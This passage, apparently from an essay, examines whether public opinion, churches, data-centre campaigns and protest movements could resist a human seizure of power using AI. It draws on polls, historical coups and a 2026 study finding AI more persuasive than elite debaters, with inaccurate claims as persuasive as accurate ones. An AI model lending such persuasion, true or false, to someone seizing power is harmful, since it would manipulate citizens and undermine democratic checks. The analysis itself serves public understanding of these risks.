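The polls partly support him. In the Annenberg survey, 50 per cent of employed Democrats worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI, compared with 32 per cent of employed Republicans. But most Republicans also wanted more regulation. By October, some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the Trump administration's support for data centres, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*.

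If Leicht is right, a Republican president who seized power with AI would face the most anger from people who already opposed him, and might lose few of his voters. A Democratic president could get a similar advantage by promising to take control of AI to save jobs. Job losses that spread to truck drivers and warehouse workers would be more dangerous for a Republican, because they would hurt more of his supporters.

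### Churches and data-centre campaigns

Churches have members, buildings and leaders whom people already trust, and they can reach people who take no interest in politics. Several have taken positions on AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document from January 2025, warned about a few powerful companies controlling the main uses of AI. Pope Leo XIV, who took office that May, said he had chosen his name partly because of AI, since Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution. Also that month, two evangelical leaders wrote to Trump that the United States should lead in AI but should not build autonomous machines that nobody could control.

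None of these statements covers what believers should do in a seizure, but church leaders have sometimes given such guidance once a crisis was under way. In February 1986, part of the Philippine army rebelled against President Ferdinand Marcos, who had claimed victory in a fraudulent election. Cardinal Jaime Sin asked people on Catholic radio to protect the rebels. Enormous crowds, including priests and nuns, surrounded the army camps, soldiers refused to attack, and Marcos fled within four days. But leaders of the same church can discourage resistance in another country, as in Argentina ten years earlier, when many Catholic bishops supported the junta.

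Local campaigns against data centres are newer and have affected AI companies more directly. The research project Data Center Watch counted at least 142 groups in 24 states and estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a huge data centre after residents packed its meetings. City Journal reports that dozens of places have since adopted moratoria, that New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for large data centres, and that Maine's legislature passed one, which the governor vetoed.

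Voters in both parties share the campaigners' objections. According to iDNES.cz, the October ABC poll found that 76 per cent of Democrats and about half of Republicans opposed building new data centres in the country, and that most members of both parties opposed building them near their homes.

Most people campaigning against data centres are worried about electricity bills, water, noise or farmland, and many might not object to the same data centre in another state. Their leverage comes mainly from planning law, and a council can refuse a permit for a new data centre much more easily than it can shut down an existing one. In a seizure, this leverage would matter less than the campaigners' connections to each other and their experience of filling public meetings. A campaign that includes both Democrats and Republicans might also find it easier than a party would to object to a takeover by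 either side.

### Payments, threats and crises

A ruler with a large income from AI could try to buy acceptance. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced benefits worth about $130 billion, including housing, higher pay and jobs. Very few people turned up on the day activists had chosen for mass protests. The money probably helped keep people at home, but senior clerics had also declared demonstrations un-Islamic, and police filled the streets.

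Payments can win support in democracies too. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito found in *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011) that poor households in Uruguay that received a monthly payment were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government than similar households that just missed the cut-off. But in 2020 Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera studied two large experiments on social programmes in Mexico and found no measurable effect on votes. People may give a ruler little credit for money they think they would get anyway.

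Promises about an AI-funded future may be less attractive than technology executives expect. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that when the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about such visions, respondents did not find them desirable. But their answers were about a distant and unfamiliar world. Someone who had just lost a job might think differently about a monthly payment they were already receiving, and might also be afraid to protest if the ruler could stop the payments.

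Foreign threats can quickly raise a leader's popularity. Gallup found that approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51 to 90 per cent within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A president might say that only he could stop China from winning the race to build advanced AI. But in the Associated Press poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, far fewer than wanted human control. Republicans cared more about competing with China than Democrats did.

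The public also has to believe in the threat used to justify a seizure. South Korea's President Yoon declared martial law, claiming that forces sympathetic to North Korea were paralysing the country, but people could see that there was no emergency. A day later, the pollster Realmeter found that about 74 per cent of people wanted the National Assembly to impeach him.

In 1992, Peruvians already knew their country was in crisis. Guerrillas were setting off bombs in Lima, and the country had recently been through hyperinflation. When President Fujimori closed Congress, around 70 per cent of people polled in the capital approved. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, suspended several constitutional rights in 2022 after gangs killed 87 people in three days, and police went on to detain more than 1 per cent of the population. Murders fell steeply. In 2024 he won about 85 per cent of the vote,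 although the constitution appeared to bar him from a second consecutive term.

An AI disaster could create similar conditions, and the public's fear of AI would help whoever promised to control it. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure systems. If that happened on a large scale, many of them might accept emergency powers that they would have rejected before. The chief executive of an AI company would have much more trouble using such a crisis, because people would probably blame the AI companies.

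### How persuasive AI is

A ruler could also use AI to argue for the takeover. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who were unusually good at persuasion. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

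AI moved participants about 13 points towards the proposal, compared with the control group. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. Debaters who then spent about eight hours practising with the AI and studying its replies reached 9.7.

AI seems to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters mainly because it wrote more. It replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human length and speed, its advantage disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were poor at telling them apart, so a ruler's AI would not have to be truthful to persuade people.

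A fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group on average, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Fading would matter less to a plotter who only needed people to stay at home for a week, but he would still have to reach them. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were paid to take part. If one adult in ten had a conversation like that, the country's average opinion would move by only 1.3 points.

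The experiments also dealt with ordinary policies, and strangers made the arguments by text. People may hold their views about who should govern them more firmly, and may listen to friends or a priest instead. Opponents of a takeover could also use AI, unless the ruler had shut off their access or had a much better system.

### Why dislike often fails to stop a takeover

People who dislike a ruler do not necessarily act on it. In the ABC poll, 17 per cent of Americans, or about 45 million adults, called AI extremely bad for society. Chenoweth associates successful protest movements with participation by 3.5 per cent of the population, which would be about 12 million people in the United States, though reaching that level does not guarantee success. Even if all the protesters came from the group that called AI extremely bad, more than one in four of them would have to turn out at the same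 time.

Each person who opposed a seizure would have a reason to leave protesting to others, since one more protester makes little difference to the outcome but still risks arrest. Organizations can make joining easier by setting a date, paying for lawyers and showing people how many others agree with them.

Opponents of AI have begun to organize nationally. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026, where the main speakers were the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. An alliance this broad could be powerful against an AI company, but it would be much less reliable against a president, because one side's supporters might have voted for him.

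When opponents are organized, a new ruler can also identify more easily whom to arrest. In Thailand, the red shirts, a mass movement that supported the elected government, had threatened to resist any coup. On 22 May 2014 the army commander, Prayuth Chan-ocha, invited rival political leaders to talks, detained them, and announced that the army had taken power. Over the following weeks the army summoned hundreds of politicians, academics and activists and banned political gatherings of five or more people. Small protests in Bangkok soon faded, and the generals held no election until 2019.

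Even organized resistance can fail if soldiers keep obeying. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, doctors, teachers and railway workers went on strike and huge crowds protested, but most of the army stayed loyal and the generals kept power.

Serbia's students had more success. After a railway station canopy collapsed and killed 16 people in November 2024, they occupied their universities and made decisions in open assemblies, so the police had no obvious leader to arrest. According to IPS Journal, the opposition they led has ended Aleksandar Vučić's 14 years in power. This took about two years, and the students did much of their planning in meetings that a ruler with AI surveillance could have listened to.
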